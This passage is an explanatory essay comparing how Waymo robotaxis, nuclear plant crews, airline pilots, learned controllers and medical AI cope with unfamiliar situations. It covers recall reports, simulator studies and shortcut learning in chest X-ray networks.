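The unusual situations of 2025 and 2026 mostly required the cars to interpret something, and quick reactions helped little. Some of these situations may not have been strictly new to the cars. Waymo had prepared them for dark traffic lights and school buses, and outsiders cannot check what else they encountered in training.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco. A single dark signal is easy to handle because drivers treat the junction as a four-way stop. Waymo's cars followed this rule and got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But sometimes a car first sent a request for confirmation to a remote worker, who could answer its questions but not steer it. According to Waymo, so many requests arrived at once that they created a backlog. Some cars stopped while they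 waited for an answer, which added to the congestion.

The unfamiliar condition was the number of dark signals, and delays can grow quickly once requests exceed what the assistants can answer. Suppose they can answer 100 requests a minute. At 90 a minute, nobody waits long. At 120, the backlog grows by 20 every minute, so after half an hour 600 cars are waiting and a new request takes six minutes to reach an assistant. Waymo said it had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. It promised to give the cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively, a change that only another large power cut can properly test.

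On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. Its system detected water that might be too deep to cross, but the car only slowed down and drove on, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with the regulator, NHTSA. ABC7 News' *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road* reports that this happened in San Antonio, Texas, and that nobody was hurt.

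On the same day, Waymo restricted all 3,791 cars from driving at times and in places where faster roads had a higher risk of flooding. It suspended service in San Antonio for a time, according to Transport Topics. These limits reduce the danger by keeping cars away from floods, but they don't help a car that encounters one anyway. Waymo was still developing a permanent remedy when it filed the recall in May.

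Closed freeway lanes caused more trouble, and the first fix did not prevent further incidents. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes two groups of incidents. In April, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into active construction lanes. Waymo said the software might not have recognised the construction zone, or might have given too much priority to avoiding another hazard on the freeway. If the second explanation is right, better recognition alone would not have kept the cars out.

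Waymo therefore updated its software to recognise construction zones more reliably, give them higher priority, and slow the car when it might be in one. It also made it easier for remote assistants to help a car that had entered a zone. By 29 June every driverless car had the update, and freeway rides had already resumed.

*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three on 9 November. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's cars from the state's freeways starting 11 November. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, the department cited an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering zones where people were working.

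The department also cited an incident on Interstate 280 during a traffic break, when police cars hold back all the traffic behind them. A Waymo car tried to get past and briefly drove onto the shoulder. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that an officer swerved in front of the car to slow it down. Many human drivers have never seen a traffic break either, but most would hesitate to pass a line of police cars on the shoulder.

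Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every market and filed a second recall for closed lanes, covering all 4,488 of its cars. It reported no collisions or injuries and, according to Potter, described the episodes as "largely isolated incidents". But at the end of November the company had no repair ready and was keeping the cars off freeways. Regulators had no reason to wait for an injury, since workers behind cones depend on drivers staying out of the closed lane.

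### School buses and police hand signals

American drivers must stop for a school bus flashing its red lights to pick up or drop off children. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars sometimes stopped but then drove on while the lights were still flashing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) attributes this to a conflict between two sensible aims.

The cars had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. It had caused no such problem until August 2025, when a software release changed how the system predicted what other road users were about to do. With the new predictions, a car waiting at a school bus could calculate that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and it then moved off to clear the road. The car mishandled a familiar situation because its policy had changed. The buses and the law were the same as before, so this was not a failure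 to adapt to a change in the world.

The first known incident of a Waymo car illegally passing a school bus was on 22 September 2025. Waymo later linked the fault to 12 citations but no collisions. Between 5 and 17 November it installed a correction in all 3,067 affected cars. The company believed that this made them better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). However, the school district in Austin, Texas, reported five more incidents that November after Waymo said it had updated the software.

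In a trade article reprinted by the Oregon Legislature, a school official describes providing seven buses of different makes for a four-hour session in which Waymo tested two of its cars. After the session, there were "another two or three violations". The test took place in a car park and everybody expected it, so it may have reproduced the look of a stopped bus without the surrounding traffic that led to the software's errors.

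In one later incident, a person made the decisive mistake. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the federal board that investigates transport accidents, describes how an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus on 12 January 2026. Three other vehicles passed the bus in another lane. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and a fourth vehicle passed while it waited for a reply. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, followed by the vehicle behind it. The car might well have stayed where it was without that answer.

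In November 2026 NHTSA opened a review of whether Waymo's 2025 correction had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo finished installing the update. Waymo replied that its cars had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), which also notes that the total number of incidents is hidden from the public. Both statements could be true if most of the later incidents happened during the winter, in which case the first correction failed and a later one may have worked.

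Police hand signals led to another recall in November 2026. Claims Journal reports that a Waymo car was following an officer's directions at an intersection when something briefly blocked its view of the officer, and a collision followed. A person who lost sight of an officer behind a passing lorry would normally assume that the last instruction still applied. Waymo finished updating the cars on 6 November, too recently to know whether the fix has worked.

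### How often do people make the same mistakes?

These cases are weak evidence that people handle unusual roads better than machines. As with cockpit emergencies, calculating a failure rate requires a count of every encounter, and almost nobody has published one. Waymo's 11 incidents in the autumn of 2026 would be a failure rate of 1.1% if its cars met 1,000 closed freeway lanes, but 0.011% if they met 100,000. Comparing the 13 incidents in spring with the 11 in autumn also doesn't show whether the June update helped, because the cars may have met many more closures in one period than in the other.

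Data on human drivers give an idea of the harm these situations cause but not how often drivers handle them badly, because the figures leave out drivers who turned round at floodwater or stayed out of closed lanes. US health officials attribute more than half of flood drownings to people driving into floodwater, so people also make the San Antonio car's mistake, often fatally. About 900 people a year die in crashes in US work zones, though only some of these crashes involve a driver entering a closed lane.

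The best data on human drivers are about illegal passing of school buses. The association of state directors of school transport asks bus drivers to count illegal passes on a single day each year, and its recent surveys imply around 40 million passes per school year nationally. But the survey does not count the drivers who stopped, and it covers every kind of road. In the Austin case, five other vehicles passed the bus, one of them only after the Waymo car had moved off, but the investigators' preliminary account does not give the number that waited. Waymo's safety board looked at how often people pass school buses before it decided on the 2025 recall. The recall filing contains no figures from that review, so outsiders can't check the claim that the corrected cars did better than people.

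Reporting is also uneven. Robotaxis carry cameras, regulators require their operators to report crashes, and passers-by often film them. When an ordinary driver enters a closed lane by mistake and gets out again, there is usually no record of it. This makes robotaxis look worse in a simple count of incidents. But the robotaxi record is incomplete too. When NHTSA opened the first school bus investigation in October 2025, it didn't yet have a count of earlier incidents, but inferred that they were likely because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week.

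A rough calculation suggests that people still handle closed freeway lanes better than Waymo's cars do. Suppose 20,000 vehicles pass a set of cones in one night. If one driver in a thousand drove between the cones, 20 vehicles would enter the work area. Crews could hardly work there under those conditions, so the human rate must normally be well below that. Waymo's cars would have needed about 7,000 encounters with closed lanes in the Bay Area on 18 May to have had a rate as low as one in a thousand. The whole national fleet capable of driving on freeways had 3,871 cars. They therefore almost certainly did much worse than people that day, although it was their worst day on record and their average must be better.

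There is no similar calculation for floods. One incident in millions of miles cannot show whether the cars enter deep water more or less often than people do, because nobody knows how many floods they reached. The same is true of hand signals, where the recall describes one collision. The faulty software clearly made Waymo's cars worse around school buses than they had been, but it is still unclear whether they were ever worse than people.

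None of this contradicts the injury figures. The recall filings and the reports on them describe 24 incidents in closed lanes, 12 citations at school buses and one flooded road. If each of these 37 had been a serious-injury crash, adding the 3 that did happen would give 40, still fewer than the 58 expected at the human rate. None of the 37 caused a collision. The calculation favors the cars in some respects, because there were more school bus incidents than citations and the benchmark leaves out freeways. Even so, closed lanes are too rare to affect the total much. The cars meet intersections on every trip, so doing well there prevents hundreds of injuries.

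However, the average would be a poor guide if a rare mistake could do unusual harm. Hitting a road crew or several children would count as one serious crash in the benchmark, the same as a crash that breaks a driver's leg.

Waymo could supply much of the missing data. Its cars record their surroundings, so the company could count the closures, stopped buses and officers they met and publish the share they handled correctly. Collecting the same data on human drivers would require cameras at those places that recorded everyone who drove past, including the drivers who did nothing wrong. Researchers could then compare how people and machines handled the same situation on the same night.

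### One fault in every car

In each of its three recall reports on school buses, floods and construction zones, Waymo estimated that 100% of the recalled cars had the fault. This is because cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake in the same situation, whereas human drivers learn separately and have different bad habits.

The average number of mistakes need not be higher as a result, but they come in clusters. Take 1,000 drivers who each have a 1% chance of mishandling a closed lane on a given day. If they err independently, about 10 of them will go wrong each day, and rarely more than 20. If they are perfect copies in identical situations, none goes wrong on 99 days out of 100, and on the remaining day all 1,000 do. The average is 10 in both cases. For N drivers with an error chance of p, the spread (the standard deviation) is

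independent drivers: √(N · p · (1 − p)), about 3 here

identical drivers: N · √(p · (1 − p)), about 99 here

Real robotaxis fall somewhere in between, because they reach a place at different times and in different traffic. But their errors did cluster in spring 2026, when five of the 13 incidents in closed lanes happened on one day in Phoenix and seven on another day in the Bay Area. The blackout also caused problems for many cars at once, even though they treated the signals correctly, because they depended on the same group of assistants at the same time.

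Because failures cluster, a good record is less reassuring. A fleet can go for months without trouble because it has not yet encountered the combination of cones, signs and traffic that its software handles badly. The record also covers many versions of the software. Most of the 271 million miles were driven before the latest release, and the school bus fault shows that a release can break something that earlier versions did well. Age or illness can also worsen a person's driving, but thousands of people do not lose the same skill in the same month.

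Sharing software also has a benefit, because a correction that works for one car can work for all of them. Waymo installed its school bus update across the fleet in 12 days, faster than any driving school could retrain 3,000 people. But it is hard to tell whether a correction works. After the June update, the company had to wait for its cars to meet more closed lanes in real traffic, and it learned in the autumn that some cars still entered them.

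## Process control and flying: trained operators in events their procedures do not cover

In a simulator, researchers can give the same fault to a dozen crews and count how many cope. On the road, nobody counts the drivers who come to a closed lane and stay out of it. Nuclear plant and airliner crews are also about the best people to test, because they are licensed, retrain regularly, and are there partly to handle events that the automatic systems and written procedures don't cover.

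### Three Mile Island

In a reactor like the one at Three Mile Island, pumps drive water through the core to carry heat away, and high pressure keeps the water from boiling. A partly filled tank called the pressurizer maintains that pressure, and the operators used its water level to judge how much water the whole reactor held. On 28 March 1979, a relief valve on top of the tank opened, as it should have, but then stuck open. A light on the control panel showed the command sent to the valve, not its position, so the crew believed the valve was shut.

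As steam escaped, the pressure fell and water elsewhere in the reactor began to boil. The steam pushed water up into the pressurizer, so the water level there rose while the reactor was running out of water. The crew had been trained never to let the pressurizer fill completely. When the emergency pumps started automatically, the crew cut back the flow, and about half the core eventually melted. A presidential commission concluded that the accident would have been minor if the operators had left the pumps running.

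The crew took a full pressurizer to mean a full reactor. This had been true in everything they had practised, so their reliance on the water level is a human example of a shortcut. The pumps were controlled by a much cruder rule, roughly that a reactor losing pressure needs water, which happened to be right. The leak went on for more than two hours, until a supervisor arriving for the next shift had the crew shut a second valve in the same pipe.

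Eighteen months earlier, a relief valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The crew there also cut back the emergency water, but after about 20 minutes they worked out that the valve was open. The reactor was running at low power and was not damaged.

### Crews in simulated reactor emergencies

After the Three Mile Island accident, the nuclear industry wrote emergency procedures meant to let operators respond to symptoms, such as falling pressure, without having to diagnose the cause. Frederick, one of the operators from the accident, later said that nobody should ever have to face a situation that an engineer had not analysed in advance (Massaiu, 2016, *Operators' Autonomous Decisions During Emergencies*).

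Roth, Mumaw and Lewis (1994), in *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies*, studied what crews do when a situation doesn't fit the procedures. Working for the US nuclear regulator, they ran emergencies on the training simulators of two plants and analysed 38 runs. The crews had four or five members. Some were on regular shifts, and others were office staff who kept up their licences.

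One emergency reproduced the central puzzle of Three Mile Island, in which the water level in the pressurizer rose while the pressure fell. Eight crews lost the water supply to the steam generators, which take heat away from the reactor. Following their procedure, they opened the pressurizer's relief valve and closed it again, after which it leaked. The procedure gave no guidance on the leak. Five of the eight crews worked out what was happening. In one of them, an operator called out that the level was "screaming up", the supervisor suspected a leak, and the crew shut a second valve before the tank was full. Another crew noticed the same symptoms but never connected them.

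Three of the eight crews (nearly 40%) missed the leak in this scenario, although all had presumably studied the 1979 accident. Roth and colleagues estimate in their summary that about 10% of crews had difficulty, based on the fact that at least one crew went wrong in every scenario.

In another scenario, water leaked from the reactor into a low-pressure system that runs through a neighbouring building. The 11 crews had a procedure that included the instruction to "identify and isolate the leakage" but no steps for doing so. Eight crews found a single explanation that fitted all the symptoms. Two believed they had two separate leaks, and one knew only that the low-pressure system had a problem.

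Five of the 11 crews started with an implausible theory, and three of those five later replaced it with a better one. In all three crews, the better theory came from someone who had not proposed the first. Similarly, a newcomer found the open valve at Three Mile Island. Several copies of one AI model might be less able to correct each other in this way, because they would tend to make the same mistake.

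Crews often hesitated to act on what they had worked out. Ten of the 11 crews thought of closing a valve that might stop the leak, but four of them delayed, three because their procedures did not include it. In the relief-valve scenario, a note in the procedure let crews start emergency injection of water if conditions got worse, but six of the eight crews said afterwards that they thought they had to wait until an instrument reached a specified value. This supports the suspicion that training can discourage improvising. But the crew at Three Mile Island caused damage by acting on its own theory, and the procedures Roth and colleagues studied would eventually have protected the core even if a crew never understood the fault.

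Later studies at the Halden laboratory in Norway measured how much worse crews do when a familiar emergency takes an unfamiliar form. Swedish crews faced two emergencies, each in a standard version like those used in training and in a complicated one. *Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance* (2016) gives the number of crews that failed to take the main action in time:

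| Emergency | Standard version | Complicated version |
|---|---|---|
| Burst tube in a steam generator | 1 of 14 failed | 7 of 14 failed |
| Loss of water to the steam generators | 0 of 10 failed | 7 of 10 failed |

When the emergencies were made more complicated, the trained operators' success rate fell from 93% to 50% in the first and from 100% to 30% in the second. However, the researchers made the complicated versions much harder than anything likely to happen in a real plant.

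In the complicated version of the burst tube, a steam pipe broke at the same moment and the radiation alarms that normally reveal a burst tube failed. In the other emergency, crews had to start a last-resort form of cooling once two of the three steam generators were less than 12% full. Two of the three gauges stuck just above 12% while the real level fell to zero, so the gauges would never have shown that it was time to start. All seven crews that missed the deadline started the cooling within the next 25 minutes.

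An automatic system that relied only on those gauges would never have started the cooling, so people coped better here than a simple machine would have. At Three Mile Island, where something different had gone wrong, the simple machine responded correctly and the people overrode it. A rule that depends on a gauge fails when the gauge sticks, but a person can notice that the reading disagrees with everything else in the room.

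Operators don't always notice a false reading, however. During the burst-tube emergency, a relief valve stuck partly open. All seven crews whose indicator showed it open ordered the second valve shut within five minutes. None of the seven crews whose indicator wrongly showed it closed did so. The same kind of false reading had misled operators at Three Mile Island decades earlier, though five minutes gave these crews little time to start doubting the instrument.

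Massaiu reviewed three Halden studies to find out whether operators help or harm when they depart from the procedures. In one study of six Swedish crews, about 60% of the deliberate actions that the current step did not call for made the plant safer. Crews that departed more often did neither better nor worse overall, but the better crews got more of their departures right. Poor decisions came mainly from gaps in the operators' knowledge of engineering, for example of how heat moves through a plant in conditions they had seldom seen.

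Whether 60% is good depends on what would have happened if the crew had followed the written plan. If the plan could not have worked, a crew that improves matters 60% of the time is well worth having. If the plan would have worked slowly, the losses in the other 40% of cases may outweigh the time saved.

In another of the studies, the two of five US crews that followed the procedures most strictly did worst. When the steam generators lost their water, these two crews needed 118 and 137 minutes of emergency injection to cool the reactor, while the others needed 57, 73 and 96. This isn't evidence that improvising beats procedures in general, because the researchers designed the events so that following the procedures literally would cause trouble. Massaiu adds that the written guidance became vaguer as an emergency went on, and that training usually covers only about the first hour.

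### Delays and side effects

An operator who correctly understands what is wrong may still have to wait minutes to see the result of an action. Psychologists have studied how people cope with this delay by giving them simulated systems they had never controlled before.

In one experiment by Dietrich Dörner's group in Germany, people had to regulate the temperature of a cold store by hand after its thermostat had failed. The temperature responded to the control wheel only after a delay. Many people turned the wheel too far, saw no effect, turned it further and then had to reverse. Some came to believe in odd rules, such as that certain numbers on the dial worked better than others. The thermostat's operation had suited the delay, although it involved no understanding of the store.

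Dörner also studied side effects in Tanaland, an imaginary region of East Africa where 12 people were free to act as they chose to improve life for farmers and herders. Most of them improved food supplies and medical care, which worked at first, but the population then grew faster than the harvest, and nearly all of them ended with a famine. In Sweden, Berndt Brehmer had people direct crews fighting simulated forest fires. They did much worse when reports from the crews arrived late, and they rarely adapted their strategy to the delay.

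John Sterman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology measured the mistake in the beer game, in which four players run the stages of a supply chain from brewery to shop. Customers buy four cases a week, then eight from the fifth week on. Nothing else changes, but orders take weeks to arrive. In his 1989 analysis, Sterman described each player's orders with this formula, slightly simplified:

order = expected demand + α · (desired stock − actual stock − β · extra cases already on order)

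Here α is how strongly the player reacts to a shortage, and β is the share of the cases on their way that the player takes into account. β should be 1, but Sterman found that it averaged about a third.

Suppose a player is 12 cases short, tries to make up the whole shortage at once (α = 1), and has to wait three weeks for delivery. With β at 1, the player orders 12 extra cases once. With β at 0, the player orders 12 extra cases in each of the three weeks, and 36 arrive. With β at a third, the extra orders are 12, 8 and about 5, so about 25 cases arrive, about twice the shortage.

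Teams' costs averaged about ten times those of the same formula with well-chosen settings. The formula had an advantage because Sterman chose its settings by simulating the same game. The players were students and business executives with no training for the task, so the results are better evidence about people's first attempts than about licensed operators. But an operator in an unfamiliar emergency is also making a first attempt, and the crew at Three Mile Island likewise relied on a sign that no longer meant what they thought it did.

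### Practised emergencies in unpractised forms

Airline pilots rehearse emergencies until they respond correctly almost every time. Steve Casner, a psychologist at NASA, and two airline pilots tested 18 working Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator to see whether this skill carries over to emergencies that appear in unfamiliar ways. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015) reports that all 18 responded correctly when the emergencies looked as they did in training. The pilots often struggled or made critical errors when the same emergencies arose in ways they had not met before.

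The correct response was the same each time, so the pilots had to recognise which emergency they were in rather than invent a response. They had little practice at recognising emergencies, because in training they usually knew what was coming.

Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017), in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, point out that Casner's team did not check how surprised the pilots really were. They designed a stricter test around the aerodynamic stall, in which the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle. The pilot has to push the nose down, which feels wrong in an aircraft that is already sinking. (The crew of Air France 447, lost in 2009, mostly held the nose up.)

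Twenty airline pilots first practised recovering from eight kinds of upset. They repeated the last one until they got it right, which took two or three attempts on average. Each pilot then met the same stall twice, once with a warning and once without, and half had the unannounced stall first. Before the unannounced stall, the researchers told the pilots they would be judging illusions of movement and asked them to rate their motion sickness on a scale beside the throttles. A sudden tailwind then cut the airspeed by 75 knots in five seconds.

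Landman and colleagues scored whether the pilots disconnected the automatic throttle first, began by pushing the nose down, kept pushing for long enough, and adjusted the trim to help. Pilots had significantly more trouble following the procedure when the stall surprised them, although they had practised it earlier that day. Distraction may explain some of the effect, since the pilots were looking away from their instruments when the stall began. This makes it harder to isolate the effect of surprise, but real emergencies also begin while pilots are looking at something else.

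Landman (2018) found that pilots who trained with more varied and less predictable exercises applied more of what they had learned in unexpected situations. Chen (2026) notes that US and European regulators now include surprise in training for such upsets. Landman's finding is similar to Madan's argument that varied experience helps a machine to generalise.

A flight computer can't be surprised, so it would respond the same way to an unexpected stall as to an expected one, but a false reading can make it respond wrongly. In 2018 and 2019, software on two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor on each indicated that the wings were close to a stall. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. The crews knew something was badly wrong and tried to counteract the software, but could not regain control in time.

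### United 232 and flying by thrust alone

On 19 July 1989, the tail engine of a DC-10 flying from Denver to Chicago broke apart, and the fragments cut the lines of all three hydraulic systems. A DC-10's rudder, elevators and ailerons move only with hydraulic power, so the pilots could no longer steer in the normal way. No procedure covered this, because the designers had thought that losing all three systems was practically impossible.

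The crew of United 232 still had the two engines under the wings. More thrust on the left engine turned the aircraft to the right, and more thrust on both raised the nose because the engines push from below the wings. Dennis Fitch, a DC-10 instructor on board as a passenger, came forward and worked the throttles while the captain and his crew handled everything else.

Keeping the aircraft steady was much harder than working out how to turn it. Without its tail controls, it rose and sank in slow waves of about a minute each, and the engines took several seconds to respond. If a pilot added thrust on seeing the nose drop, it would take effect too late and make the next wave bigger. The crew had to act ahead of the motion, and people in the cold-store experiment found that kind of anticipation very difficult. The crew reached the airport at Sioux City, Iowa, 44 minutes after the failure, but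 the aircraft hit the ground at several times the normal rate of descent. Of the 296 people on board, 112 died.

The investigators asked other pilots to try the landing in a simulator and concluded that no crew could have counted on landing safely. They praised the crew highly, and people often cite the flight as proof that humans can invent solutions that no machine would have found.

However, other crews have tried the same method, with very different results. In 1985, the crew of Japan Airlines 123 also lost all hydraulics and used the throttles for about half an hour before the aircraft hit a mountain, killing 520 of the 524 people on board. By several accounts, Fitch had tried flying on throttles alone in a simulator after hearing of that crash. If so, the method wasn't entirely new to him. In 2003, a missile hit an Airbus cargo aircraft leaving Baghdad, and its three crew members landed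 it on thrust alone without serious injury. All three crews found that they could steer with the engines, so the outcomes differed because of the damage, the circumstances and how well each crew could carry out the method.

NASA engineers in California wrote software to do that second part of the job. The pilot dials in a direction and an angle of descent, and the computer works the throttles, sensing the start of each wave and damping it with small changes of thrust. NASA's test pilots found that they could keep an airliner roughly on course by moving the throttles themselves, but could not count on a survivable landing. In August 1995, an MD-11, the successor to the DC-10, landed safely with the computer controlling the engines and nobody using the normal flight controls.

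The MD-11 was undamaged and its pilots could have taken over with the normal controls, so the test was easier than a real emergency. Even so, there is little doubt that the computer carried out the method better. But it was following a program, and the engineers behind it had six years, a detailed accident report and as many simulator runs as they wanted, while the crew of United 232 had 44 minutes. Losing all hydraulics was therefore a familiar condition for the computer by 1995, though it would still be unfamiliar to most crews because airlines never installed the system.

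Some machines can find out how a damaged aircraft responds, which is arguably part of inventing a way to fly it. In a 2008 test for DARPA, the US military's research agency, software from Rockwell Collins landed a small unmanned version of the F/A-18 fighter after engineers dropped more than half of one wing in flight. The software adjusted its control rules to suit the damaged aircraft. Its designers had prepared it for wing damage, though not necessarily for every way the aircraft would then behave.

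Inventing a response and carrying one out are therefore separate abilities, and the case for people is much stronger for inventing. Casner's and Landman's pilots had trouble carrying out responses they already knew. Several reactor crews found explanations that no procedure contained, although a substantial minority did not. But once people have found a response that works, engineers can study it after the accident and build it into every aircraft, which leaves people to deal with the emergencies nobody has analysed yet. Bainbridge similarly complained that automation leaves people the tasks designers could not automate.

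### Direct comparisons with learned controllers and AI agents

One early comparison favoured a machine. Before their 1994 study, Roth and two colleagues tested an AI program that simulated the reasoning of reactor operators. On two versions of the leak into the low-pressure system, the program detected disturbances sooner than crews of training instructors and traced the effects of those disturbances more thoroughly. But the crews also had to carry out procedures, while the program only had to diagnose. The leak may also not have been new to the program, since its designers had supplied the knowledge of the plant that it reasoned from.

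Learned controllers have since taken over some of an operator's work. In early 2022, a program trained by reinforcement learning ran a distillation column at a Japanese chemical plant for 35 days. Operators had previously adjusted the valves by hand because conventional automatic control could not manage the column. The companies involved, Yokogawa and JSR, said the program kept the product within specification as the weather changed, and later reported that it used about 40% less steam than manual control. This is good evidence that a machine can beat operators at a difficult routine task, but the companies were trying to run the plant well and had no reason to cause faults to test the program's response.

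Power-grid research comes closer to testing unfamiliar conditions. The French grid operator RTE runs a competition called Learning to Run a Power Network, in which programs keep a simulated grid from blacking out by switching lines and adjusting power stations. In 2020, one part included an opponent that disconnected lines, and another varied the share of renewable power. The best learned programs did far better than the reference point for the scores, a controller that took no action. But entrants could train against similar attacks, and the scores did not include a comparison with professional grid operators.

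Tests of fault diagnosis in chemical plants have a similar limitation. The standard test since 1993 has been the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated plant with 20 preset disturbances. Researchers usually train a diagnostic program on examples of the same faults it later has to identify. A high score therefore shows that the program recognises known faults, much like Casner's pilots in the emergencies they had practised.

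A language model might do better with an unknown fault, because it can reason from manuals and diagrams without having seen an example. Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) write in *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* that plants still depend heavily on operators to recover from faults, especially those the control logic doesn't cover. They propose letting a model plan the recovery from documents about the plant. A separate program would then check every step, by logical rules or simulation, before anything in the plant moves.

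Researchers mostly present such models as assistants to nuclear plant operators. *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025) describes a model that receives live readings from a test rig and answers operators' questions, such as whether it is safe to raise the power. *NuHF Claw* (2026) warns that the randomness in a language model's output makes it risky to use an unconstrained agent in a reactor control room. *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (2026) tests models on the exam that US operators have to pass. Passing it would not guarantee that a model could cope with unfamiliar events, since Halden's crews were also qualified and half of them failed to isolate a burst tube in time once the alarms stopped working.

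Tests that give the same unfamiliar faults to qualified crews and to a learned controller appear to be rare, for practical reasons. Crews are expensive and hard to borrow, so a sample of 14 counts as large. Plant operators and research institutes own the most realistic simulators, while AI researchers mostly use simplified ones and compare their programs with other programs. No regulator would allow the test on a working reactor. Companies that install learned controllers benefit mostly on ordinary days, from saved steam and steadier output, so they have less reason to pay for research on rare faults.

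Choosing a fault that is new to everyone is also hard, because a simulator can only reproduce what its engineers have already modelled. The best available test would keep a set of faults secret from the crews and the model's developers, as ARC Prize does with its private games, and would include gauges that give false readings. Both sides would need the same displays, time limits and authority to depart from the procedures.

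Current general-purpose models might do well in such a test. The Halden crews had minutes rather than seconds to act, so a slow model would be much better suited to their task than to controlling a skidding car. A model that can first try its plan in a simulation also has something like the harmless experiments that made ARC-AGI-3 manageable. But the simulation would be based on the engineers' understanding of the plant, so the wrong action could appear to work if the fault was one they had never thought of. Human operators are most wanted for faults of that kind.

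## Medical diagnosis: unfamiliar hospitals, diseases and questions

Researchers have often tested doctors and machines on the same unusual cases, but they have seldom tested plant crews and learned controllers on the same unfamiliar faults. The medical results appear to conflict. Dermatologists did better than algorithms on skin conditions absent from the algorithms' training data, and radiologists easily beat general-purpose models on difficult scans. But on hard cases from a medical journal, a system built on a language model made four times as many correct diagnoses as physicians.

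### Recognising the hospital instead of the disease

The first warnings came from specialist systems that read chest X-rays. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health near Washington. They then tested it on new X-rays from those two institutions and on X-rays from a hospital network in Indiana. They measured its AUC, the chance that it gives a random X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a random one without. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect network gets 1. This network got 0.931 on the new X-rays from the institutions it had trained on, but only 0.815 on those from Indiana.

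The network had probably learned to recognise the hospital. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at NIH. A rule that ranked every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, regardless of how the lungs looked, scored 0.861. When an X-ray with pneumonia is paired with one without, the first comes from Mount Sinai and the second from NIH in about 73% of pairs, and the rule ranks these correctly. In another 25%, both come from the same hospital, and the rule is right half the time by chance, which brings the total to roughly 86%.

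A network can apply this rule because X-rays contain features that differ between hospitals, such as the style of the marker showing the patient's left or right side. When Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify where an X-ray came from, it was right more than 99.9% of the time for both institutions.

The pneumonia network's home score of 0.931 was inflated, so its fall to 0.815 in Indiana doesn't show that it read lungs worse there. When Zech and colleagues scored it on each home institution separately, where knowing the hospital is no help, it got only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. A network trained only at Mount Sinai did show some real loss, falling from 0.802 there to 0.717 at NIH. But more than half of that fall came from NIH's X-rays being harder to classify, since even a network trained at NIH scored only 0.750 on them.

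To check the explanation, the researchers assembled groups of 20,000 patients, half from each institution, and varied how common pneumonia was. When it affected 5% of patients at both institutions, the network did about as well in Indiana as it did on patients from those two institutions. When it affected 9% at one and 1% at the other, the network's score at the two institutions rose, but its score in Indiana did not.

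Taking the hospital into account is sometimes reasonable. A doctor on a ward full of pneumonia patients should suspect pneumonia more readily, but the doctor knows that this is a fact about the ward and can stop relying on it after changing jobs. The network's score combined information about the hospital with evidence from the lungs, and nobody reading the score could separate the two.

The first COVID-19 detectors were an extreme case. Their builders often took all the X-rays of infected patients from one source and all the others from another, so a network could use any difference between the sources to tell the two groups apart. *Machine learning applied on chest x-ray can aid in the diagnosis*, a paper from Lombardy, points out that many teams took their uninfected X-rays from a collection of children aged one to five. A network could do well on such data by telling adults from children.

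In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt detectors of this kind using 408 X-rays of infected patients, mostly from scientific papers and websites, and more than 112,000 uninfected ones from NIH. The detectors lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain. Maps of the regions that most influenced them often highlighted side markers, arrows and the edges of the picture. When the researchers swapped the side markers between an infected and an uninfected patient's X-rays, the detectors' estimates moved towards whichever group the new marker usually came from. The estimates moved more than they did after swaps of random patches of the same size.

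Testing a detector at a new hospital doesn't always expose a shortcut, because some shortcuts work there too. For example, a network can tell a patient's sex from an X-ray, and if more men than women are infected at both hospitals, knowing the sex will help it detect infection at both. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of their detectors' performance came from signs of the disease.

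Better data can remove some of these clues. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks designed to look for one shortcut at a time. In tests with these networks, sharpness and contrast gave away the answer in a popular COVID-19 dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. More data of the same kind doesn't necessarily help, according to *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025).

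Neither Zech's nor DeGrave's team gave the X-rays to radiologists, so their results show how much machines' performance drops at a new hospital, but not whether people's drops less. Radiologists would hardly be misled by the style of a side marker, but they may well have trouble with unfamiliar patients or equipment.

### Skin conditions missing from the training images

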